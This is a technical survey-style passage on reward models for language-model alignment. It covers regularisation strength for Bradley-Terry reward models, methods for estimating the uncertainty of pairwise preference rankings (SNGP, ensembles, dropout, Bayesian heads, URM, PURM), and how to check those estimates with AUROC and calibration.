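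It is less clear why the penalty works. The formula depends only on the batch average, so it settles the arbitrary constant that can be added to all Bradley-Terry rewards, but it doesn't directly limit their spread. Hong and colleagues argue that the penalty holds back outliers, and they give a gradient proportional to each response's own reward. Under the formula, however, every response in a batch has the same gradient. If a batch has rewards of 10, 1, −1 and −10, the average is zero and there is no penalty. If the last reward is −2 instead, the average is 2 and the penalty pushes all four rewards down equally, including the two that are already negative.

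Even so, the hidden-state norms varied less after training with the penalty. Other experiments also suggest that norms matter. Accuracy fell with a loss that widened the gap between rewards more than the ordinary loss does, while a loss that stopped widening the gap beyond a fixed margin sometimes beat the ordinary one. Removing the norm's effect entirely lowered accuracy on every test set, so the norm also seems to carry useful information.

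On RM-Bench, the penalty changed which pairs the reward model got right without raising overall accuracy. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B trained on Skywork preferences. The wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the hard comparisons, and the correct answer does in the easy ones.

| λ | Hard (%) | Normal (%) | Easy (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
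| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The gap between easy and hard accuracy shrank from 40.6 to 26.2 points. Accuracy on the normal comparisons, where the styles match, fell by 1.5 points. The reward model therefore relied less on elaborate style but became no better at recognising correct answers.

Hong and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters against the ordinary reward model (λ = 0) and, separately, against the less style-biased regularised one (λ = 0.001). Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval differed little, at 8.4% with the ordinary reward and 9.0% with the regularised one, but its average response length fell from 2,180 to 1,337.

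The method hasn't been useful everywhere. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested a similar penalty on the sum of the two rewards in each pair, with weights from 0 to 0.1, and then left it out of the standard recipe.

### Choosing the strength of the regulariser

All these methods have a weight that developers must set, and a poor choice can cancel the benefit. When Yang and colleagues used the ordinary SFT loss with 40,000 pairs, raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.005 lowered accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 80.7% to 72.4%. Published weights don't transfer well between methods or implementations, because the right value depends on the scale of each loss. For example, summing a text-generation loss over a response's tokens gives a number hundreds of times larger than averaging it.

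Trying several weights and keeping the one that does best on the unfamiliar test set makes that set part of the tuning, so its score no longer shows how the model will do on new data. Hong and colleagues picked λ = 0.001 for policy training by looking at RM-Bench scores. Yang and colleagues compared values of α on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, the same sets on which they report GRM's gains, so those gains may be somewhat overstated.

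Le and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing λ on validation pairs from HelpSteer3, the training source, and using that value for all the other datasets and models. In follow-up tests on three combinations of model and training data, it was also the best or joint best value on unfamiliar data. But it was the smallest of the three values they tried, so an even weaker penalty might have worked better.

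Familiar validation pairs may not always be a good guide, since regularisation often helps much more on unfamiliar data. GRM's gain on familiar pairs with 400,000 training pairs was only 1.1 points, small enough to miss with a validation set of a few hundred pairs. A developer with several sources of preference data can create a more demanding test by leaving out one source at a time:

1. Choose a range of weights that includes zero, with each value ten times the last.
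2. For each weight, train on all the sources but one and measure accuracy on the source left out. Repeat until every source has been left out once.
3. Pick the weight with the best average accuracy on the omitted sources, provided that no single source does much worse than with a weight of zero. If the best weight is the largest or smallest tried, extend the range.
4. Retrain on all the sources with that weight, and only then run the final test set, once.

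If all the data comes from one source, the developer can instead hold out one subject or all the responses from one language model. The held-out data should differ from the training data in the same way that the reward model's future inputs are likely to. For a reward model that will score a changing policy, holding out a language model's responses is more useful than holding out a subject.

Average accuracy may not be enough to choose λ. In Hong and colleagues' results, overall accuracy on RM-Bench stayed between 69.9% and 70.2% for every λ, while accuracy on the hard comparisons varied by almost 8 points. A validation set should therefore include pairs in which the wrong answer is longer or better formatted, with a separate score for them. The developer can make these pairs by restyling validation responses whose correctness is already known, and keep RM-Bench for the final test.

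## Computing an uncertainty estimate for a pair

A reward model that ranks most pairs correctly does not show which of its rankings are wrong. An uncertainty estimate is a second number for each pair, meant to be high when the ranking is unreliable. The reward difference is not an adequate substitute, because it can be near zero, which means a predicted probability near 50%, for two unrelated reasons.

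### People who disagree and models that don't know

Suppose a reward model trained on everyday chat scores two pairs. In the first, a user in Munich asks for a weekend trip, and one response suggests a mountain hike and the other a visit to Salzburg. Both are good, and people split evenly between them. In the second, a user asks how Danish law divides an estate, and only one response gives the correct shares. Almost any Danish lawyer would pick it, but nothing in the training data resembles the question. The model gives both pairs a reward difference of 0.1, which means a 52% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

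For the weekend trip, 52% is about right, and more labels would hardly change it. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from people disagreeing. For the estate, labels on similar questions would move the prediction towards 100%. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little similar data.

Telling them apart requires knowing how much the prediction could change without contradicting the training data. Imagine ten reward models that fit the data equally well, and let pₖ be the probability that model k gives to the first response, with average p̄. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, describes a standard way to split the total uncertainty:

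p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₖ(1 − pₖ) + variance of pₖ

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part.

| Pair | Predictions of the ten models | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend trip | All 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Danish estate | Five say 95%, five say 5% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The average prediction is 50% in both rows, so a model that outputs only this average can't distinguish them. A large reward difference doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either, since five of the ten models would rank the wrong answer about the estate first with 95% confidence.

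Xu and colleagues use only the epistemic part of the uncertainty to decide which pairs to send to a stronger judge, because a better judge can't resolve differences in taste.

### Can a single score have an error bar?

The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists several quantities that an uncertainty estimate might describe, including a reward parameter, the probability that one response beats another, and the value of a policy. Xu and colleagues argue that preference data does not define the uncertainty of the score r(x, y), which is the obvious candidate for a pointwise model.

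Adding the same constant to both responses' Bradley-Terry rewards leaves the preference probability unchanged, so even infinite preference data wouldn't determine that constant. Suppose one member of an ensemble scores two responses 1.2 and 0.4, and another scores them 6.2 and 5.4. Both members give the first response a 69% probability of being preferred, but the standard deviation of its score is 3.5. High variance in a response's score may therefore reflect real uncertainty, or only that the members have learned different constants.

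Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) had already noted in *Helping or Herding?* that this undermines common ways of combining an ensemble's scores. For instance, taking the lowest score for each response may just select the member with the lowest constant for that prompt.

The problem is specific to comparisons. If a model instead learns to predict people's ratings of each response on a fixed scale, it has a large error when its scores are all 5 points too high. *Poolwise* (2026) proves in general that a shift in scores that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect the Bradley-Terry loss, while a regression loss pulls the shift towards the one in the ratings. Such ratings are scarcer than preferences, so developers have looked for ways to make pointwise uncertainty work with comparisons.

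One way is to centre the rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues add a penalty for each training pair,

η[r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]²

with a small weight η. In the example, this pulls both members towards scores of 0.4 and −0.4, and the spurious variance disappears. The batch-average penalty of Hong and colleagues, described earlier, wouldn't be enough here, because members could still choose different constants for different prompts as long as the batch averaged zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a centring term to stop its ensemble heads from drifting apart, and *RewardUQ* calls centring crucial but often overlooked. It seems to do little harm to rankings. In *PerSPL* (2026), centring each pair's average had little effect by itself on pairwise accuracy.

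Centring answers the argument for prompts like those in the training data, but the penalty applies only to training pairs. On an unfamiliar prompt, each member's constant depends on how the centring generalises, so the members' constants can differ again where uncertainty matters most.

The other way is to measure the variance of the reward difference, in which the constant always cancels. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) compared the two variances on RewardBench, using ten linear reward heads trained on the hidden states of a frozen Gemma-2B model with the same data and settings. The table gives the average variance across the ten heads, for rewards on a scale from 1 to 20.

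| RewardBench category | Variance of the chosen response's reward | Variance of the reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the errors in the two rewards were independent and equally large, the variance of the difference would be twice that of a single reward. In the reasoning category it is about 1% of that, so nearly all the variation in the scores is common to both responses. Chat has the least uncertainty of any category when measured by single rewards, but the most when measured by differences.

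These results support the objection to error bars on single scores, but they also show that a pointwise model can provide a meaningful uncertainty estimate for a pair if developers compute it directly from the differences between the two responses' scores. *RewardUQ* instead finds the highest and lowest plausible reward for each response and compares the top of one interval with the bottom of the other, which adds the two widths together. For the reasoning pairs in the table, this would add two standard deviations of about 2.2 each, although the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.3. *RewardUQ* centres its ensembles, which should reduce the overestimate.

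The variance in the difference can be small just because the two hidden states are nearly the same. With linear heads, the difference is the dot product of a head's weights and h⁺ − h⁻, so every head gives a difference near zero when h⁺ and h⁻ are close. The ten heads may agree about one of RewardBench's buggy-program pairs, for example, because the bug barely changes the frozen network's hidden state. The standard deviation therefore has to be compared with the size of the difference. A standard deviation of 0.3 is small for a difference of 3 but large for a difference of 0.1.

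### How SNGP estimates uncertainty from one pairwise model

A pairwise model has no free constant, so predicting which response wins is ordinary classification. Many methods exist for estimating uncertainty in classification. Xu and colleagues chose the spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP) because it needs only one model and one evaluation per pair. SNGP estimates how far a new pair lies from the training pairs.

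The model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the 6,766 training pairs of HelpSteer2-Preference. It reads the prompt and both responses as one text, and its last hidden state, h, has 4,096 entries.

**Spectral normalisation.** A pair's distance from the training data is informative only if different pairs have different hidden states. Reward training teaches the network only to predict preferences, so it may give an unfamiliar pair the same hidden state as a familiar one. Spectral normalisation limits how far a layer's weight matrix can stretch any vector. If the limit is 1 and the matrix can stretch a vector to at most 2.5 times its length, the method divides every weight by 2.5.

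This preserves distances because each block of a transformer adds its output to its input. If the added part never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, two inputs that start 1 apart end up between 1 − L and 1 + L apart. If L is 0.9, they end up at least 0.1 apart.

Xu and colleagues normalised only one linear layer, in the last block, and set its limit to 1. At that limit the lower bound is zero, and the earlier blocks have no limit. Their model therefore doesn't have the guarantee that motivates SNGP, so experiments are needed to show whether distance in its hidden states tracks unfamiliarity.

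**Random features.** A Gaussian process predicts a new pair's label mainly from the training pairs nearest to it. An exact version would have to compare each new pair with every training pair, so SNGP approximates it with a list of D random features:

φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Ωh + b)

The matrix Ω and the vector b contain random numbers that stay fixed throughout training. Xu and colleagues used 4,096 features. For two hidden states h and h′, the inner product of their features is approximately

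⟨φ(h), φ(h′)⟩ ≈ exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2)

The similarity between two hidden states is 1 if they are identical, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. The raw logit is a weighted sum of the features, g = ⟨w, φ(h)⟩. Training uses the usual preference loss to adjust w and the language model together.

**The extra pass.** After two rounds of training, Xu and colleagues froze the weights and ran through the training data a third time to record where it lies. The weights have to be final by then, because any further change would alter the features. The pass builds up a matrix and then inverts it to get the covariance Σ:

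Σ⁻¹ = τI + sum over training pairs of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

In this formula, pᵢ is the predicted probability that the first response wins, I is the identity matrix, and τ is 0.001. Each training pair lowers the epistemic uncertainty for pairs with similar features. The contribution is largest, at 0.25, for training pairs predicted at 50%, so epistemic uncertainty is correctly low for a pair that resembles many training pairs on which people disagree.

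**The uncertainty score.** For a new pair with features φ, the score is

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

and the model's final output is g/u. (This u is a number, unrelated to the vector of reward-head weights in earlier formulas.) Xu and colleagues set λ to 10. If g is 2.0 and u is 1.45, the output falls to 1.38, and the stated confidence drops from 88% to 80%.

To interpret u in a simplified case, suppose k training pairs have exactly the same features as the new pair, the model predicted 50% for each of them, and all the other training pairs have unrelated features. Then φᵀΣφ = 1/(τ + 0.25k), because φ has a length of about 1.

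| Matching training pairs, k | φᵀΣφ | u | Confidence when g = 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 58 |
| 36 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 80 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.18 | 84 |

In practice, u stays near the bottom of this range, and it exceeded 1.45 for only 1.9% of RewardBench pairs. One likely reason is that the 6,766 training pairs, each used in both orders, give 13,532 inputs for only 4,096 features, so few combinations of features are absent from the training data.

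Averaging the sigmoid over a Gaussian spread of logits gives almost the same formula with λ = π/8, or about 0.39. With that value, u would be 1.02 in the example and the confidence would still round to 88%. Setting λ to 10 exaggerates the correction about 25-fold but doesn't change the order of the pairs, so u is better suited to ordering pairs than to giving calibrated probabilities.

Dividing by u can't reverse a ranking in a single order either, because u is always at least 1 and g/u has the same sign as g. SNGP therefore only lowers the stated confidence and doesn't correct a wrong ranking. The one exception can occur when the outputs for the two orders of a pair are averaged, if the order of the responses affects g more than their content does. Suppose that g is 1.0 in favour of response A when A comes first, and 1.1 in favour of B when B comes first. The average of the raw logits slightly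 favours B. If u is 1.1 in the first order and 1.4 in the second, the outputs are 0.91 for A and 0.79 for B, so their average favours A.

Adding SNGP changed accuracy little. The SNGP model scored 79.3% on held-out pairs, compared with 80.1% for an ordinary pairwise model. The scores were 87.3% and 87.7% on RewardBench, and 68.0% and 68.7% on RM-Bench.

### What the alternatives cost

Other estimators get their uncertainty from several models, from random changes to one model, from a formula for the reward head's weights, or from a model that outputs a distribution of rewards. The table compares the resources they need with those SNGP needs. K is the number of ensemble members or random samples. URM and PURM, described below, are the two models that output distributions.

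| Estimator | Training | Scoring | Kind it is meant to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP pairwise model | One model and an extra pass over the data | One pass per pair, or two for both orders | Epistemic |
| K reward heads | K small heads on one network | One pass per response | Epistemic |
| K LoRA adapters | K fine-tuning runs | K passes per response | Epistemic |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One DPO run | One pass per response through two models, repeating one output layer K times | Epistemic |
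| Bayesian linear head | One head and an extra pass over the data | One pass per response | Epistemic |
| URM | One model, trained on ratings | One pass per response | Aleatoric |
| PURM | One model | One pass per response, then comparisons with stored results | Both, in one number |

Pairwise scoring takes a lot of compute for groups of responses. Comparing every pair among four responses in both orders takes 12 passes through an SNGP model, while a pointwise model with several heads needs four. *RewardUQ* tested base models with up to 32 billion parameters but limited LoRA ensembles and dropout to models with up to 4 billion because of the compute they require.

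### Ensembles and dropout

In an ensemble, each member k gives its own reward difference dₖ for a pair. The estimate is their average, d̄, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation:

s = √[(1/(K − 1)) · Σₖ (dₖ − d̄)²]

If five members give differences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6, then d̄ is 0.8 and s is 0.16. If they give 2.8, −1.2, 0.8, 2.0 and −0.4, d̄ is still 0.8 but s is 1.6, and two of the five members reverse the ranking.

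The ensembles that need the least compute put several small reward heads on one network. Heads trained on the same data can converge to the same solution, so *RewardUQ* penalises each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. The data outweighs this penalty on familiar pairs, so the heads give similar scores, but more of their initial differences remain on unfamiliar pairs. Because the heads share the network's hidden states, their scores can't differ because of information those states leave out.

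LoRA ensembles allow more variety because each member has its own small matrices throughout the network as well as its own reward head, so the hidden states differ too. The members still start from the same pretrained model, which makes them too similar, according to Eisenstein and colleagues. These researchers pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each. For each size and task, the standard deviation of the 25 reward models' accuracy on familiar data was at most 1.2 points. The reward models disagreed much more on responses selected by best-of-n. Two models from different pretraining runs chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time, though some of those responses may have been almost equally good.

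When one reward model selected responses, others from the same pretraining run overrated them compared with models from different runs, so their agreement partly reflected a shared error. An ensemble of LoRA adapters or heads on one pretrained model will therefore tend to understate epistemic uncertainty. Using models from separate pretraining runs helps but is usually too expensive, and even these models share some errors. In one example, every model in an ensemble gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question.

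Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single model. The version that *RewardUQ* tested starts with an implicit reward model and sets randomly chosen entries of the hidden state to zero just before the final layer. Each random pattern, or mask, mₖ gives a different reward:

rₖ(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x; mₖ) / π_ref(y | x)]

During DPO training, the model uses a random mask that sets some entries to zero for each example. To score a pair, it applies K masks and computes the mean and standard deviation of the results. The results vary more when the prediction depends on only a few entries. The standard deviation is meant to approximate epistemic uncertainty, but it also depends on the share of entries set to zero, which the developer chooses.

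Implicit rewards can't all be shifted by an arbitrary constant, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. Training can still raise or lower the probabilities of both responses in a pair together, by shifting probability from or to responses outside the pair. The difference between their rewards is therefore safer to measure here too.

### A Bayesian linear head

For an explicit model with a frozen network, the spread of plausible reward heads can be calculated without training an ensemble. The method begins with a Gaussian prior over the head's weights and uses the training pairs to narrow it. A Laplace approximation treats the result as another Gaussian, centred on the best-fitting head, with covariance H⁻¹:

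H = λI + sum over training pairs of p(1 − p)(h⁺ − h⁻)(h⁺ − h⁻)ᵀ

Here λ sets how narrow the prior is, and p is the predicted probability of the chosen response. The matrix is nearly the same as in SNGP, but uses differences between hidden states instead of random features. *RewardUQ* uses the standard deviation of a single reward, √(hᵀH⁻¹h). The standard deviation of the difference between two responses' rewards is √(ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ), where Δ = h₁ − h₂.

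The earlier two-entry example shows how different these can be. The hidden states were (1.0, 0.2) for "yes" and (0.2, 1.0) for "no", so Δ is (0.8, −0.8). If λ is 1, the weights p(1 − p) are left out for simplicity, and labellers have compared the two answers 100 times, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.10, but the standard deviation of the reward for "yes" is 0.85. After a million comparisons, the first figure falls to 0.001 and the second is still 0.85. Every comparison gives information about the direction (1, −1), in which the answers differ, and none about (1, 1), which they share. More preference data therefore cannot remove the remaining uncertainty in the reward for "yes", which illustrates Xu and colleagues' argument about single scores.

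*RewardUQ* also leaves out the weights p(1 − p) so that it can update H with little computation as new labels arrive. Since these weights never exceed 0.25, leaving them out treats each comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. In directions with plenty of data, this makes the estimated standard deviations at most half as large as they should be. A developer can multiply all the estimates by a constant to compensate, but no single constant is right for both well-covered and poorly covered directions.

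Unlike SNGP, a linear head gives low uncertainty to any pair whose hidden states are nearly the same, even when the subject is unfamiliar. The reward difference for such a pair is also small, so the ratio between the reward difference and its standard deviation is more informative than the standard deviation alone.

### Models that predict a distribution of rewards

The methods so far treat the reward as fixed but imperfectly known. Another approach treats it as variable, because people and their moods differ, and trains a model to predict the reward's mean μ and standard deviation s.

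Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained such a model, URM, on HelpSteer2's ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. Because it learns from ratings, its scores have no free constant. For a rating R, the loss is, apart from a constant,

ln s + (R − μ)²/(2s²)

Over many similar responses, this loss is lowest when s² equals the average squared error of the prediction. Lou and colleagues interpret the predicted variance, summed over the qualities, as aleatoric uncertainty. That is reasonable when the predicted mean is accurate, but a model that predicts the mean badly will also learn a large s, so the estimate can include some of the model's errors.

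They also tried drawing a reward at random from the predicted distribution and penalising its squared distance from the rating. The average penalty is (μ − R)² + s², which training can always reduce by making s smaller. In their runs, s fell to about 0.01. This version ranked responses better, but its s no longer measured disagreement among people, so they used the first loss for uncertainty.

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they trained three URMs with different random seeds and took the largest gap between any two of their rewards. They also used the largest variance predicted by any of the three, a measure intended to combine epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Training and scoring with three models takes three times as much compute as with one.

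PURM, from Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, learns means and standard deviations from ordinary preference pairs. It averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the possible rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = average of σ(z), where z is Gaussian with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂²

Reducing the variance makes a training label more probable if the model ranks the pair correctly, while increasing it makes the label more probable if the model ranks the pair wrongly. Contradictory labels therefore keep the standard deviations large.

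However, a preference label provides only weak evidence about s. For example, the probability is 80% both when the means differ by 1.38 with no variance and when they differ by 2.0 with a combined variance of about 2.8. Comparing several responses to the same prompt can help distinguish these cases, but many datasets have only one pair per prompt.

PURM doesn't use s directly as its uncertainty, because a given spread matters less when the means are far apart. It measures how much two reward distributions overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1:

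overlap = √[2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)] · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(s₁² + s₂²)))

When both standard deviations are 1, the overlap is 0.88 if the means differ by 1 and 0.14 if they differ by 4. A response's uncertainty is its average overlap with many other responses, most of which answer different prompts.

PURM's training loss depends only on μ₁ − μ₂, so adding 5 to both means for a prompt changes neither the loss nor any predicted preference. But it can reduce the overlap between their reward distributions and that of a typical response to another prompt from 1 to 0.04, which makes the pair look far more certain. An unusually high reward also gets low uncertainty, even if the reward is a mistake. Measuring the overlap between the two responses in a pair would remove the effect of the added constant, but for a given spread this overlap would be highest when the means are equal, whether that is because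 people disagree or because the model lacks data.

Sun and colleagues offer two experiments as evidence that PURM captures both kinds of uncertainty. In the first, as they reversed more of the training labels, PURM's average uncertainty rose until about half were reversed and then fell, as aleatoric uncertainty should. In the second, the average was higher on maths, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text than on English chat, as epistemic uncertainty should be. But PURM combines both kinds in one number, so you can't tell from a high value which kind is present for a particular pair.

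The uncertainty estimate from a five-member ensemble didn't track the share of reversed labels. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure, but it may be correct behaviour for an epistemic estimate. If half of a large set of labels are reversed, well-trained members should all predict close to 50% and so agree with one another.

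## Checking whether uncertainty identifies the misranked pairs

An uncertainty estimate can be soundly derived and still be no higher for misranked pairs than for the rest. To check this, a developer needs to compare the uncertainty with the model's errors on labelled pairs, preferably unfamiliar ones.

Suppose a reward model ranks seven of ten labelled pairs correctly. The table lists the pairs from least to most uncertain. The last column gives the accuracy on the pair in that row and all the pairs above it.

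| Pair | Uncertainty | Ranking | Accuracy up to this pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | Right | 100 |
| 2 | 1.11 | Wrong | 50 |
| 3 | 1.15 | Right | 67 |
| 4 | 1.18 | Right | 75 |
| 5 | 1.22 | Right | 80 |
| 6 | 1.26 | Right | 83 |
| 7 | 1.31 | Right | 86 |
| 8 | 1.35 | Wrong | 75 |
| 9 | 1.40 | Right | 78 |
| 10 | 1.52 | Wrong | 70 |

### From accuracy bands to AUROC

The simplest check is to split the pairs into bands by uncertainty and compare the reward model's accuracy in each band. Here the accuracy is 80% for the five least uncertain pairs and 60% for the other five. A proper test needs far more pairs, because one pair in a band of five changes the band's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Even an accuracy of 80% measured on 100 pairs has a standard error of 4 points.

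A developer who plans to set doubtful pairs aside will want to know the accuracy on the remaining pairs. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses "coverage" for the share of cases kept and "selective risk" for the error rate among them. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

In the example, discarding the three most uncertain pairs raises accuracy from 70% to 86%. Discarding three at random would leave it at 70% on average, and a perfect estimate would raise it to 100%. Discarding more pairs then lowers accuracy, to 50% when only two are left, because the model misranked pair 2 with low uncertainty.

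Both checks depend on the cut-off the developer chooses. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all possible cut-offs in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen misranked pair has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correctly ranked one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the uncertainty gives no information about which pairs are misranked, and 1 means it separates the misranked pairs from the rest perfectly. The example has 3 × 7 = 21 comparisons. Pair 10 is more uncertain than all seven correctly ranked pairs, pair 8 is more uncertain than six of them, and pair 2 is more uncertain than one, so AUROC is 14/21, or 0.67.

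AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so it can be high even when most of the flagged pairs are correctly ranked. Suppose a model misranks one pair in 100, and a cut-off flags 60% of the misranked pairs and 20% of the correctly ranked ones. The cut-off flags 33 correctly ranked pairs for every misranked one. For this reason, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for the share of flagged cases that are errors.

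### Why good calibration is not enough

A reward model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that it ranks 70% of pairs correctly when it states 70% confidence. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups the pairs into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) · |accuracy − average confidence|

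A model that states 70% confidence for each of 1,000 pairs and ranks 700 of them correctly has an ECE of zero. But its confidence is the same for every pair, so it can't help find the 300 errors, and its AUROC is 0.5. Another model might state 99% confidence for its 700 correct rankings and 98% for its 300 wrong ones. Its confidence separates the errors from the correct rankings perfectly, yet its ECE is almost 29 points if all the pairs fall in the same bin.

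Rescaling can fix calibration without making confidence any better at separating misranked pairs from correctly ranked ones. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on real user conversations and converts the gap d between two scores into a confidence, σ(ad + b), with a and b fitted on half of RM-Bench's normal comparisons. On the other half, the ECE was below 3%. For any positive a, larger gaps get higher confidence, so rescaling leaves the order of the pairs unchanged. Both halves also came from the same benchmark, so the result is weak evidence about calibration on unfamiliar data.

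AUROC and calibration can also diverge without any rescaling. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) measured uncertainty at three successive steps in chains of reasoning. AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.76, but calibration was worst at the last step.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) converted the scores of RewardBench 2's reward models into the probability that each of four responses is the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate and to rank higher on the leaderboard. This link was strongest for focus and safety and weakest for maths and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in the last two domains because a small slip can make a whole answer wrong.

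A more demanding test is to train a second model to predict the reward model's errors from the pairs themselves. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) proves that if no such predictor does much better than the classifier's own confidence, the confidence separates errors from correct predictions about as well as possible at every level of coverage. If the second model does better, the pairs contain information about errors that the reward model's uncertainty doesn't capture. The guarantee covers only the kinds of predictor that the developer considers.

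### How strongly SNGP's uncertainty tracks errors

Xu and colleagues tested their SNGP pairwise model, which measures how far a pair lies from the training data, on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Average uncertainty was higher on both benchmarks than on HelpSteer2-Preference, the source of the training pairs. The gap also appeared when they grouped pairs by the size of the predicted reward difference.

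This shows that the estimate responds to unfamiliar data, but unfamiliar pairs aren't always harder to rank. The model was both more uncertain and more accurate on RewardBench than on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. One likely reason is that people disagree more about the HelpSteer2 pairs, which limits accuracy without adding epistemic uncertainty.

Evidence about individual pairs is more relevant. Xu and colleagues split each benchmark into ten equal bands by uncertainty and found that accuracy tended to fall as uncertainty rose. The p-values for the rank correlation were below 10⁻²⁹ on RewardBench and 10⁻¹³⁶ on RM-Bench.

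A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong if there were really none. With enough pairs, even a very weak correlation gets a tiny p-value. These values must have been computed from the individual pairs, since ten bands, even in perfect order, could not give an exact p-value below about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The correlation can be estimated from the p-value and the number of pairs. For n pairs and a rank correlation ρ, the test statistic is roughly |ρ|√n. A p-value of 10⁻²⁹ corresponds to a statistic of about 11.3, so the correlation across 2,985 pairs is about −0.2. The same calculation for RM-Bench's 11,943 comparisons also gives about −0.2, although the p-value there overstates the evidence because the nine comparisons for each prompt are not independent.

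A correlation of −0.2 is a little better than it sounds, because one of the variables is only right or wrong. If e is the share of misranked pairs, then

|ρ| = √(12e(1 − e)) · (AUROC − ½)

With 13% of pairs misranked, even perfect sorting by uncertainty would give a correlation of only −0.58. The formula gives an AUROC of about 0.68 on RewardBench and 0.64 on RM-Bench. The uncertainty is therefore informative but far from reliable, since a misranked pair has lower uncertainty than a correctly ranked one in about a third of comparisons.

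Some of the correlation between uncertainty and errors may come from differences between subjects. On RM-Bench, the SNGP model scored 91% in safety and 54% in code. If it gave every code pair a higher uncertainty than every safety pair, uncertainty would correlate with errors across the benchmark but would not help find the errors within code. A developer should therefore calculate AUROC separately for each subject.

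### RewardUQ's comparison of four estimators

*RewardUQ* compares four of the estimators described earlier: an ensemble of 20 small reward heads on a frozen network, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 masks, and a Bayesian linear head. The base models were general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The latter are Qwen3 models that Skywork had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs.

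The researchers chose each estimator's settings on UltraFeedback. They then trained on about 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, 77,000 from Skywork's public collection or 273,000 from Tulu 3's, and tested on RewardBench.

Each response gets an interval around its reward, and the model counts as confident about a pair if the two intervals don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs that the model ranks correctly and confidently, and the confident-false rate is the share that it misranks confidently. If the first five pairs in the ten-pair example are the confident ones, the rates are 40% and 10%.

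*RewardUQ* combines the two rates, CT and CF, into a ranking score. With w as the ordinary ranking accuracy, the score is

CT/(w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF/((1 − w) + 0.2w)

The example scores 0.40/0.76 − 0.10/0.44 = 0.30. If the model had no uncertainty estimate and treated all ten pairs as confident, it would score 0.24. But a model with 90% accuracy and no uncertainty estimate would score 0.62. The score rewards accuracy heavily, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better uncertainty estimate.

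The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of estimator. Starting from a Skywork reward model raised both accuracy and the confident-true rate, especially for the Bayesian head and the ensemble of heads, which leave the network beneath them unchanged. With general-purpose Qwen3 models, these two estimators did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout.

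Better hidden states probably explain much of this, but the Skywork models also had an advantage in the comparison. They had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs, so RewardBench was probably more familiar to them.

Scores improved less and less as the base models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Larger models ranked more pairs both confidently and correctly, but their confident errors fell more slowly. Suppose a larger model cuts the share of misranked pairs from 20% to 10%, but the share that are confidently misranked only from 4% to 3%. Confident errors then make up 30% of all errors instead of 20%, even though there are fewer of them. Most of the small models' predictions were close to 50%, and these models were slightly overconfident about the rest.

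Calibration was similar for all four estimators. *RewardUQ* reports an ECE below 0.10 in all configurations and a calibration error below 0.04 for the upper and lower bounds. The second result is less reassuring because this error counts only cases where the true frequency lies outside the bounds, so useless bounds of 0% and 100% for every pair would have zero error.

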